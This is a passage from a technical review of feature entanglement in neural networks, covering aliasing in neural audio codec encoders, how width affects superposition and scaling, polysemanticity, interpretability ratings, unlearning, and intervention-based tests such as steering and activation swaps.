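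The other two encoders output too few numbers to keep every possible waveform, at least if they are linear or have limited precision. In EnCodec, much of the reduction comes from a narrow final layer rather than from striding. The encoder starts with 32 channels and doubles them at each of its four downsampling steps, so after the last stride it still has 512 × 150 = 76,800 numbers per second. The final layer then reduces the 512 channels to 128. Stable Audio compresses far more than EnCodec. It also compresses more than an earlier version with the same 64 channels and half the total stride, for which *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024) reports a ratio of 32 to 1.

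The count for DAC also changes after the encoder, because DAC quantizes its latent by replacing each vector with the closest combination of entries from fixed lists. It uses nine lists of 1,024 entries, or 90 bits per time step and about 7,750 bits per second. It looks up each entry in a space of 8 dimensions, so the quantized vectors vary in at most 72 of the latent's 1,024 dimensions. Quantization loses information, but the study's argument concerns the strides before it.

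#### Evidence from reconstruction

DAC reproduces the original waveform fairly closely, which should be difficult if folding destroyed a third of the components in ordinary sound. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 3,000 ten-second excerpts of speech, music and environmental sound using SI-SDR, which compares the energy of the original waveform, after rescaling, with the energy of the error. At 8,000 bits per second, DAC scored 10.75 decibels, meaning the error had about 8% of the signal's energy. Its output covered frequencies up to 22,050 Hz.

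A decoder can invent plausible detail, so Cosme-Clifford warns against inferring from good output that the encoder represents pitch or timbre directly. SI-SDR penalizes invented detail fairly strictly, though, because a high score requires the right phases as well as the right spectrum. DAC's training includes a loss from a second network that learns to tell real audio from reconstructions. When Kumar and colleagues removed that loss, SI-SDR fell from 9.12 to 1.07 decibels, while measures of spectral similarity changed little. The full model's score would be hard to explain if the latent had lost most of what the collapse rate counts as merged.

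The collapse rate also does not track reconstruction quality. It is nearly the same for DAC (0.312) and Stable Audio (0.320), yet Evans and colleagues measured very different waveform accuracy for the two. On instrumental music, DAC scored 11.30 decibels and Stable Audio 6.28. On everyday sounds, the scores were 5.05 and −0.93, where a negative score means the error had more energy than the signal. The difference fits the count of latent numbers better than the collapse rate does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in training data, latent rate and use of quantization, and Evans and colleagues caution against strict comparison.

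### What the peaks can establish

The correlation of 0.99 confirms that energy appears in the latent where sampling theory predicts. Since the prediction uses only the strides and the input frequencies, it should hold for almost any weights, including random ones. Cosme-Clifford presents this as a strength, because a designer can calculate the collapse rate before training. For the same reason, the result can't show what training preserved.

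The average collapse rate depends on the test signals as much as on the encoders. Over half of the signals have fundamentals chosen as simple fractions of each encoder's latent rate, which makes their harmonics coincide. For Stable Audio, those fundamentals run from about 1 to 20.5 Hz, at or below the lower limit of human hearing. The appendix requires another group, the near-harmonic signals, to have fundamentals of at least 50 Hz but below the latent rate, which is impossible at Stable Audio's latent rate of 21.53 Hz. The figures of 31–35% are therefore weak evidence of how often the harmonics of real music share a class.

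Synthetic signals were a reasonable choice, since measuring collapse requires knowing the true components. But their frequencies stay constant for three seconds, while a singer's pitch drifts and a plucked string's sound fades. According to the study, results on natural audio may differ.

A researcher could test injectivity directly by taking two components that share a latent frequency, varying their strengths and phases independently, encoding the mixtures, and training a decoder to recover the strengths from all the channels together. If a flexible decoder with enough training examples failed, the encoder would probably have merged the components. Success would show that they had folded to the same latent frequency but that their strengths could still be recovered.

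### Choosing a sampling rate and a stride schedule

Cosme-Clifford also fixed one set of musically realistic signals and searched over stride schedules. For input rates of 16, 24 and 48 kHz, the schedules fell into two clusters, one with much more collapse than the other. For 22.05 and 44.1 kHz, they clustered near perfect preservation. Cosme-Clifford recommends these two rates and describes them as having low factor complexity.

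That description is misleading, because 44,100 has 81 divisors, more than the 64 of 48,000. But 44,100 is divisible by 4 and not by 8, so dividing it by 8 or any higher power of two gives a fractional latent rate. At DAC's 86.13 Hz, the fundamental of a 100 Hz note is 512/441 of the latent rate, and its harmonics would not repeat a class until far above the audible range.

This advantage depends on the note being exactly 100 Hz. At 100.1 Hz, with EnCodec's latent rate of 150 Hz, the six harmonics have remainders of 100.1, 50.2, 0.3, 100.4, 50.5 and 0.6 Hz. All six differ, so the collapse rate is 0 instead of 0.5 if only exact matches count. But the remainders form three pairs only 0.3 Hz apart, and separating the two in each pair would take about three seconds of audio. In the standard tuning of Western music, most notes have irrational frequencies in hertz, so their harmonics never coincide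 exactly at any of these rates. The study treats near-coincidences separately, as a problem of resolution. They may be the usual case for real instruments, and if so, the factors of the sampling rate should matter much less than the latent rate.

The order of the strides doesn't affect the alias classes. Every intermediate rate is a whole multiple of the final one, so folding in stages moves a component to the same frequency as folding once. Strides of 2, 4, 8, 8 therefore produce the same collapse rate as strides of 8, 8, 4, 2. Order can still affect the number of channels at each stage and the length of time each kernel covers, neither of which the collapse rate measures.

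Total stride is also hard to study in isolation. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) trains versions of DAC on 16 kHz speech that differ only in their strides. Each latent step takes 120 bits, so the bitrate is 6,000 bits per second at a latent rate of 50 Hz and 750 at 6.25 Hz. A drop in quality at the lower latent rate could come from the longer stride or from the lower bitrate.

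A wider latent can compensate for some of the lost time steps. *Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders* (2026) varied latent width and latent rate together. For speech recognition and for answering questions about spoken passages, the best width grew as the rate fell. This would be expected if extra channels help separate components that folding overlaps, but extra channels also add capacity. *Elastic Time* (2026) leaves Stable Audio Open's autoencoder unchanged and adds a network that dynamically reduces the latent rate from 21.5 Hz to as little as half that.

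### How finely a channel can resolve frequency

Components with different latent frequencies may still be hard to separate. Folding with reflection at DAC's latent rate puts the first six harmonics of a 100 Hz note at 13.9, 27.7, 41.6, 30.7, 16.8 and 2.9 Hz. The first and fifth are only 2.9 Hz apart, as are the second and fourth. A channel that responds to a range 8 Hz wide will pick up both members of a pair. Cosme-Clifford calls the spacing divided by the channel's bandwidth the separability ratio, and treats two components as not independently accessible when it is below 1. For these pairs, the ratio is about 0.35.

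The receptive field limits how narrow a channel's response can be. Two tones 1 Hz apart take a second to drift through a full cycle relative to each other, so an activation that depends on a tenth of a second of sound can barely distinguish them. The limit is roughly

Δf = sampling rate / receptive field,

with both measured at the same point in the network. If the receptive field is in latent steps, the numerator is the latent rate. If it is in input samples, the numerator is the input rate.

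#### Predicting bandwidth from the architecture

Without using any trained weights, the study also estimates the bandwidth that an encoder's most selective channels will reach. The simulation replaces every kernel longer than 1 with a bell-shaped one of the same length, then combines the layers one by one through convolution. At each layer with stride s, it keeps every s-th value and divides the sampling rate by s. The estimated bandwidth is the width of the final response at half its maximum power.

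For comparison, Cosme-Clifford played 300 pure tones through each encoder, recorded how strongly each channel responded and kept the channels with one dominant peak. The table gives the narrowest of them:

| Encoder | Narrowest measured | Predicted | Error | Error relative to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 14.16 Hz | 16.03 Hz | 1.87 Hz | 13% |
| DAC | 8.30 Hz | 8.25 Hz | 0.05 Hz | 0.6% |
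| Stable Audio | 1.47 Hz | 2.06 Hz | 0.59 Hz | 40% |

The study emphasizes that all errors are below 2 Hz, but Stable Audio's narrowest channel is only 1.47 Hz wide, so its error is about 40%. The simulation ranks the three encoders correctly, which is useful, but ranking only three cases is not a demanding test. The close match for DAC is also uncertain. A separate table tracking the simulated bandwidth through DAC's layers ends at 9.42 Hz, not 8.25 Hz, and the text elsewhere gives 8.30 Hz as the mean bandwidth of DAC's channels, not the narrowest.

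#### The gap that does not reproduce

The study reports that even the narrowest channels are 10 times (EnCodec), 35 times (DAC) and 31 times (Stable Audio) wider than the receptive field allows. It concludes that the encoders greatly underuse the resolution available to them. The kernel lengths, strides and dilations (gaps between the positions that a kernel reads) in its appendix are enough to check this:

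| Encoder | Receptive field in input samples | Resolution limit | Narrowest channel relative to limit | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 2,718 | 17.7 Hz | 0.8 | 10 |
| DAC | 7,978 | 5.5 Hz | 1.5 | 35 |
| Stable Audio | 31,818 | 1.4 Hz | 1.1 | 31 |

In consistent units, the narrowest channels are close to the limit. Leaving out the dilations, as the study's written formula does, would shorten DAC's and Stable Audio's receptive fields and make their ratios even smaller. EnCodec's ratio can be below 1 because the limit is approximate and because the encoder contains an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information across time steps and so extends the receptive field beyond that of the convolutions. For Stable Audio, the limit of 1.4 Hz is closer to the measured bandwidth than the simulated value is.

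If these figures are right, the best channels are about as selective as the architecture permits, and narrower ones would require longer receptive fields. Most channels are less selective, and in DAC, 825 of the 1,024 have broad responses with several peaks.

Another weakness is the narrow range of test tones. They ran from 1 Hz to half the latent rate (75 Hz for EnCodec, 43 Hz for DAC and 10.8 Hz for Stable Audio), so none was high enough to fold. They covered less than 1% of each encoder's input range, and for Stable Audio all of them were inaudible. A channel that responds narrowly around 10 Hz may respond quite differently to the many higher frequencies that fold to 10 Hz.

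#### Broad channels can still separate components together

Components may still be separable when every channel responds broadly, because a linear combination of channels may isolate a tone that no single channel does. The receptive-field limit applies to a single activation. A decoder that reads several consecutive latent steps covers a longer stretch of sound and can resolve finer differences.

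Work on decoders supports this. As described in the first section, a linear probe recovered the pitch of synthetic tones almost perfectly from neurons that individually tracked it only moderately. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* reports that EnCodec's decoder also responds strongly to synthetic pitch and tempo, and that non-linear probes again extract more than linear ones from natural audio. These results show that the bandwidth of a single channel is a poor guide to what can be recovered from the whole latent. They don't refute the claim about separability, because recovering the pitch of a single tone is easier than isolating one component of a chord. Cosme-Clifford treats poor separability as repairable and proposes a change of basis, built from narrow frequency filters, to expose the components.

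### Building frequency structure into the encoder

A designer can instead start with filters that select narrow bands. SincNet (2018), a network for raw audio, learns only the lower and upper cutoff frequencies of each filter in its first layer. LEAF (2021) uses bell-shaped filters and learns their centre frequencies and bandwidths. In both, a channel's position on the frequency axis is explicit from the start.

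Narrow bands also make folding harmless. DAC's input covers 0 to 22,050 Hz, which divides into 512 bands of 43.07 Hz, half its latent rate. If each channel contained only one band, sampling it at 86.13 Hz would move the band down to between 0 and 43 Hz without overlapping anything, and its original frequencies could be identified from the channel it was in. Real filters have sloping edges and overlap somewhat, but DAC has 1,024 channels, twice the number of bands, which would leave room for this.

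Cosme-Clifford considers that such front ends overcome both limits by design, but did not test SincNet, LEAF or any similar network. These front ends require retraining, and the usual versions serve a different purpose from codecs. LEAF, for example, was designed for classification and keeps the smoothed energy in each band, which discards the phase that a codec needs to reproduce a waveform. Training the same codec with and without band-limited filters, at equal latent rate and width, would show whether making components easier to access reduces reconstruction quality.

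## Whether larger models are less entangled

Larger models are less entangled in some respects but not in others, because "size" covers several quantities and each cause of entanglement depends on different ones. Stride determines which frequencies fold together. Feature overlap depends on layer width and how many features are active at once. A model with more parameters may differ in any of these or in none.

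The audio study in the previous section does not settle whether larger models are less entangled. Cosme-Clifford compared three architectures with different strides, widths and kernel lengths, but did not test a series of model sizes. The effect of size on folding therefore has to be derived mathematically, while its effect on overlap can also be measured in language models.

### Which parts of size matter

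Two networks with the same number of parameters can fold their input frequencies very differently, because folding depends on the stride and the parameter count does not. A convolutional layer with C input channels, D output channels and a kernel of length k has C · D · k weights, plus one constant per output channel. With 64 channels on each side and a kernel of length 8, that is 32,768 weights. Doubling the kernel length doubles this number, and doubling both channel counts quadruples it. Changing the stride from 2 to 4 adds no weights, but it doubles the number of input frequencies that fold into each output frequency.

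| Change | Effect on entanglement | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| More channels | More folded mixtures for later layers to combine, and more room for features | The frequencies that fold together in each channel |
| More layers, same strides | Longer receptive field, so potentially finer frequency resolution | Folding, and the number of dimensions per layer |
| Wider latent | Less overlap between a given set of features | The latent rate |
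| Larger total stride | More frequencies fold together | The parameter count, if kernels and channels don't change |
| More or different training data | Different features, or different directions for the same features | Strides and dimensions |

Folding within a single channel occurs regardless of model size, because the folding formula contains the stride and the length of the signal but not the number of channels, layers or weights. With the same stride and signal length, each channel in a million-channel network folds together the same frequencies as the channel in a single-channel network.

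Loss of information depends on the number of channels, because later layers can combine channels that fold the input differently. Stable Audio's latent would need 4,096 channels instead of 64 to hold as many numbers per second as the recording. If every layer is widened by the same factor, a layer that halves the number of values it receives still halves it, because its input grows along with its output. But the wider layers can preserve more of the original recording, which stays the same size.

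Depth affects frequency resolution. Adding a layer with a kernel of length 7 after DAC's last stride would extend the receptive field by 6 latent steps, or 3,072 input samples, and lower the resolution limit from 5.5 Hz to 4.0 Hz. With 1,024 channels on each side, the layer would add about 7.3 million weights. The latent rate would still be 86.13 Hz, so the same frequencies would fold together. This fits Zhang's image experiments, in which doubling a network's depth improved its consistency much less than adding a blur.

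### How overlap changes with width

The effect of width on overlap is easiest to calculate when the feature directions are equally spread. Let W be the matrix whose columns are d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. They are equally spread, in the sense needed here, if

WWᵀ = (d/m) · I,

where I is the identity matrix. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy this, and so does a regular pentagon. The constant is d/m because the squared lengths of the directions add up to d, and the m dimensions share that total equally. For any feature i, it follows that

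Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = wᵢᵀWWᵀwᵢ = (d/m) · wᵢᵀwᵢ = d/m.

This sum includes the feature's product with itself, which is 1, so its squared overlaps with the other features add up to d/m − 1. For the three directions, this gives 1/2, which matches two overlaps of −1/2, each with a square of 1/4. For the pentagon, it gives 3/2.

The proof of the Welch bound showed that no other arrangement of unit directions has a lower average. Each feature's summed overlap depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, so it stays the same if a model twice as wide learns twice as many features.

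Interference on a particular input behaves differently, because a reading picks up only the features that are active on that input. Suppose each feature is active with probability E/d, so that E features are active on average. Suppose also that active values have random signs and a mean square of 1. The expected squared interference in one reading is then

(E/d) · (d/m − 1) = E · (1/m − 1/d).

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, this is close to E/m:

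| Features d | Dimensions m | Active features E | Summed squared overlap | Expected squared interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.045 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.0225 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 19 | 0.0238 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 9 | 0.045 |

If the number of active features stays at 50, doubling the width halves the squared interference, even if the total number of features also doubles. The typical size of the interference is the square root of this value, so it falls by less, from about 0.21 to 0.15. Doubling the total number of features again makes almost no difference, but doubling the number active at once cancels the benefit of the extra width.

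Widening a layer helps less with editing a feature than with reading one. If a researcher adds 1 to feature i, the linear reading of feature j changes by wᵢ · wⱼ. The squared changes across all other features add up to d/m − 1, which is 9 in both the first and second rows. The wider layer spreads the same total over twice as many features, so each reading changes less.

The claim "regardless of size" therefore holds for total overlap if the number of features grows in proportion to width, but not for interference if E stays fixed. Nobody knows which assumption fits real networks. A sentence has the same number of properties whichever model processes it, but a larger model may represent more of them. Shi and colleagues also caution that bounds from this kind of calculation apply only to linear readings at one layer, for features with equal variance, and don't directly limit a non-linear decoder's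 error or the loss on a task.

### The evidence from language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their loss, which measures prediction error, falls roughly as a power law as the models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that shrinking overlap between features explains much of this improvement.

Liu and colleagues began with a version of the toy model of superposition in which some features occur more often than others. They changed the weight decay to control how much the features shared dimensions. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's direction, so only the more frequent features keep theirs. The researchers call this weak superposition. In its ideal form, the model represents the m most frequent features without interference and ignores the rest. A reversed form of weight decay pulls the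 length of every direction towards 1. This produces strong superposition, in which the model represents all the features with overlap.

The two regimes respond differently to width. Under weak superposition, the error comes from ignored features and is proportional to their total frequency. If the feature with rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the ideal loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, the error comes from squared overlaps between features, and the loss falls roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves it.

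The second result held in the toy model for several frequency distributions, including exponential and linear ones, but changed when frequencies fell very steeply with rank. In the experiments, the exponent appeared to be the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), which rises above 1 when α is greater than 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain that only about m²/2 directions can have equally small overlaps. The remaining features overlap more, and they dominate the loss if the model has concentrated on representing the most frequent features well. Liu and colleagues observed this rule and gave reasons for its two extremes, but did not fully derive it. The average number of active features scaled the loss without changing the exponent.

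They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The last matrix in such a model, the language-model head, contains one direction for each token. Treating tokens as features, they found that the mean squared overlap between these directions fell approximately as 1/m. To compare the models' losses, they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

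where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size and can differ between model families and test datasets. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew roughly as m^2.52, where m is the width, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.5 times as wide. If squared overlap falls as 1/m, it would be about 60% lower in the larger model.

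This is good evidence that token directions overlap less in wider models, but weaker evidence about features in general, because a vocabulary doesn't grow with the model's width. With 50,000 equally spread token directions, d/m − 1 falls from 49 at a width of 1,000 to 11.5 at a width of 4,000. The measurement covers the favourable case, in which the number of features stays fixed. The number of more abstract features inside the model might increase as it grows, and measuring the language-model head can't establish whether it does.

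The overlap result also provides little information about training, because two random directions in m dimensions have an expected squared overlap of exactly 1/m. Token directions would follow the same rule if training only kept them about as spread out as random ones.

The link between overlap and loss is harder to establish, because these models became deeper as they became wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss probably comes from processing in the layers rather than representation. They argue that a well-proportioned model balances the two parts, so both could fall at a similar rate. That would explain the fitted exponent, but it also means we can't use the exponent to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection whose mechanism nobody has yet established.

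Depth may matter more in the largest models. Liu and colleagues observe that developers seem to have scaled models from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers. On their account, extra layers of the same width would not reduce overlap between features. They also suggest encouraging superposition, because models of equal width had a lower loss when more features shared dimensions. A model that performs better may therefore still superpose its features.

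### Polysemantic units in networks with room to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that polysemantic units can arise by chance, not only from a shortage of dimensions, even when every feature could have its own unit. Making a layer wide enough for all its features therefore may not eliminate them.

The toy network has n features, at least as many hidden units, and random starting weights. Training increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while a penalty on activations shrinks all weights by the same amount. The penalty outweighs the growth for all but the largest weights, so each feature ends up on a single unit, usually the one where its weight started largest.

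Two features have the same largest unit with probability 1/m, where m is the number of units. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs share a largest unit. If their weights on that unit have the same sign, each feature interferes with the other's reading, and training pushes at least one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those described earlier, which causes no interference while only one of them is active, so they keep sharing the unit. Half of the pairs that share a unit have opposite signs, which leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic units.

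*Incidental polysemanticity*, a research post on the same work, reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of polysemantic units followed the formula, which gives 64 for 256 units and 4 for 4,096. The layer would need more than 16,384 units to bring the expected number below one. Greater width helps, but such collisions become rare only when the number of units is roughly the square of the number of features. If features and units increase in proportion, the fraction of polysemantic units stays the same, at about a quarter when there are equal numbers of each.

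These features also overlap, since two features with opposite signs on one unit have an inner product of −1. Overlap between two directions therefore does not prove a shortage of dimensions either.

No input to the toy network had two features active at once, so features could share a neuron with unusually little interference. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features were active together often enough. One of the researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely are, but agreed that the effect was worth testing. Lecomte et al. also found that noise in the units can cause incidental polysemanticity, so the activation penalty is not essential.

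If real networks contain many such units, changing how they train may be more effective than making them larger. The post suggests splitting a shared unit into two copies, halving their outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. It does not report a test of this.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model can seem to respond to several concepts because its inputs share a word with several meanings. A comparison of polysemantic units across model sizes would need to separate this effect from superposition.

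### Human ratings of single units

In 2023, the most direct test of whether larger networks had clearer units used image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) considered it plausible that larger models would have clearer units, since they could give features their own units instead of superposing them.

The study tested nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units.

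When the examples were natural images, all the models scored around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The newest models, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did worse than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between networks trained on 1 million images and versions pre-trained on 400 million. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate a unit, models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower.

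The absolute scores overstate how clear the units are. In the basic task, one of the two new images was among those that activated the unit most, and the other was among those that activated it least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose images with less extreme activations, scores fell sharply.

These ratings measure how well people can predict a unit's response from examples, not how many features the unit represents. If a unit responds to dog noses and metal poles, and both appear among its examples, a participant can choose correctly every time. A unit may also score poorly because it responds to a single feature that people don't recognize. The ratings also can't distinguish a rotated set of separate features from superposition, because they test units and not directions. A larger model could have less overlap between its features while its units remain just as hard to interpret.

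The models also differed in architecture and training, and the largest had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The study is good evidence that, within this range, larger and more accurate models did not automatically have clearer units. It does not isolate the effect of width, and its findings can't be extended with confidence to current models, which are far larger.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

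*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a more pessimistic view, that a network's internal organization may stay poor even when its output becomes perfect. The paper calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled, in the paper's sense, if behaviours that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the background.

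Their main example compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it at every position produces the whole image. The activity of each hidden unit also forms an image, which makes the internal computation easy to inspect.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly selected images they liked and a program produced mutated versions of the networks that generated them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first network's image using gradient descent, the standard method.

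The two networks produce practically identical outputs but have different hidden units. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different units correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after many layers of irregular patterns. Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network alters the skull in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth, while equivalent changes in the trained network distort it.

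One objection is that the trained network may contain the same orderly features in a rotated basis, so that they are mixed but not lost. To test this, Kumar, Clune and colleagues looked at the principal directions of the activations and changed the weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any basis. The Picbreeder network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not. This makes a simple rotation unlikely, although it doesn't exclude every change of coordinates. They also found disorganized representations with standard ReLU networks and with two other Picbreeder images.

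The two skull networks have the same architecture but are organized differently, so parameter count does not determine organization. The reason for the difference is less clear. Picbreeder's users chose networks over many generations, and networks whose mutations changed an image in sensible ways had more chances to produce attractive descendants. Gradient descent was used only to match one finished image, and its objective did not reward making that image easy to vary. Picbreeder's networks also grew from smaller ones. Kumar, Clune and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself and expect similar problems with other methods that optimize a single fixed objective.

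The extension to large models is mostly an analogy. One piece of behavioural evidence comes from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When asked to add the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it answered 10 in all three. This suggests that the type of object interfered with the addition, but it is only one pair of questions.

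Kumar, Clune and colleagues accept that such errors become rarer or disappear in larger models. They argue that the representation may not have improved, since the trained skull network makes no visible errors despite being badly organized. The argument is sound, but it also means that a lack of errors can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. A test would have to examine the internals of models of several sizes, which the skull experiment did not do.

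*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently when someone changes one part of them. This explains why ordinary benchmarks may miss fracture, but the paper is a theoretical reply and adds no evidence that large models are fractured. The claim that this form of entanglement occurs "regardless of size" is still a hypothesis.

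### Changing the training while keeping the size fixed

Training data can change how much a feature overlaps with others even if the network's dimensions stay the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured this in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had four layers and represented 12 features in 4 dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute overlap with any other feature. The Welch bound implies that at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more.

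The features were repeating sequences from three sources. The researchers varied the share of training data that came from one source and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features overlapped heavily with others. As its share increased, their entanglement fell sharply and approached that of the other features, about 0.8. That is still far above the theoretical minimum, so training did not spread the feature directions as evenly as possible.

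Li and colleagues then trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of toxic content. They increased the forum's share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points and trained two models at each step. With 25% forum text, linear probes on the model's activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average than with none. More of the probes also reached high accuracy, which means that more parts of the network represented toxicity clearly.

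Better probe accuracy is consistent with less overlap but doesn't prove it. A feature can become easier to detect because its signal is stronger, even if its direction is no further from the others. The result does show that comparisons across model sizes have to control for training data, since larger models often train on more text. More examples of a rare feature could make it look less entangled, whatever the model's width.

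Training can also separate whole areas of knowledge. This matters for unlearning, which tries to remove one area of knowledge without damaging the rest. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that every unlearning method it tested performed worse when the examples to forget and those to retain were close together in the model's representation. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. When the STEREO method erased one concept, a measure of how well other concepts were preserved was 31.96 for castles, which had an estimated entanglement of 0.27, and 1.81 for dogs, which had an estimated entanglement of 0.89. In both studies, the more entangled material might also have been harder to preserve for other reasons.

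Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models on English Wikipedia, all with 254 million parameters and the same architecture. In each layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. For part of training, biology articles updated only those weights, and they switched the reserved weights off for a random tenth of the other articles. Across the six models, this part ranged from 0 to 100% of training, in steps of 20 percentage points.

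To check the result, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each passage and measured how far apart biology and non-biology passages were. All three of their measures showed greater separation with more special training, especially between 40 and 60%. They then applied three unlearning methods and compared the damage to other knowledge once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

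| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Increases the error on biology while continuing to train on other text | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Moves the weights away from their starting values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower |

The baseline is the model that had no special training. The result for WDR is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. With RMU, the model with 20% special training did about as well as the most separated models, so the damage did not exactly follow the degree of separation.

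The special training also changed where biology knowledge was stored, not just how separate it was from other subjects, because the method was originally a way to concentrate a subject in particular weights. The unlearning methods did not use information about which weights were reserved, but knowledge confined to a small group of weights may still be easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Their measures also compare whole subjects, which can move apart while the features within each remain in superposition.

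Since all six models have the same number of parameters, the experiment can't show whether larger models are easier to edit. It does show that the same edit can cause four times as much damage in one model as in another of the same size trained on the same articles.

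## How interventions test for entangled features

The most direct test for entanglement is to change one factor and measure what else changes. Researchers often train probes instead, because training one requires only recorded activations and labels. But a successful probe shows only that a simple decoder can recover a factor from the activations. The network may still mix that factor with others or never use it.

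Both can happen with the units a + b and a − b from the first section. A linear probe for a is always right, although neither unit measures a alone. If the next layer subtracts the second unit from the first, the result is 2b, which does not depend on a, but the probe is still always right. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that, in the language model BERT, the accuracy of a probe for a property does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on that property.

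Probes can succeed on untrained networks, because random weights preserve some information about the input. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes that classified short stories reached about 40% relative accuracy on a language model with randomized weights.

### Four tests

A researcher can intervene either on the input or on the activations:

1. Change one factor in the input and hold the others fixed. Run the network on both versions and record how much each unit changes.
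2. Change one unit, or move the activations along one direction, partway through a run. Let the later layers finish and measure the change in every factor, either in the output or with probes on a later layer. In language models, researchers call this steering.
3. Erase a feature by finding the directions that carry it and setting the activations' components along them to zero. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from erasing equally many random directions.
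4. Swap one feature's value between two inputs. Run the network on both, copy the feature from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as if only that factor had changed.

The result of a swap depends on what the researcher copies. Suppose two units hold a + b and a − b. In the first run, a = 3 and b = 5, so the units hold 8 and −2. In the second run, a = 7 and b = 1, so they hold 8 and 6. Copying the first unit from the second run into the first run changes nothing, even though a differs between the runs. Copying the second unit changes both a and b. To change only a, the researcher has to copy half the sum of the units from the second run, which is 7, and keep half their difference from the first run, which is 5. The units then hold 12 and 2.

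### The response matrix

The results of changing one input factor at a time fit in a response matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor:

| Unit | Change when a rises by 1 | Change when b rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 |
| a − b | 1 | −1 |

Every entry is non-zero, so each unit responds to both factors. Taking half the sum and half the difference of the units gives new coordinates with a diagonal matrix:

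| New coordinate | Change when a rises by 1 | Change when b rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 1 | 0 |
| Half the difference | 0 | 1 |

A change of basis M turns the response matrix R into MR. Features are mixed without loss when some M makes MR diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal. For a single unit that holds a + b, R is the row (1, 1), and no multiplication can make its two entries differ. For three overlapping directions in a plane, R has two rows and three columns, so no linear map can give all three features their own coordinates.

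In a non-linear network, the matrix also depends on the starting input. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along one axis and are read through a ReLU, raising the second feature lowers the first feature's reading when that reading is positive, but has no effect on it when it is already zero. A researcher therefore has to repeat the test from many starting inputs.

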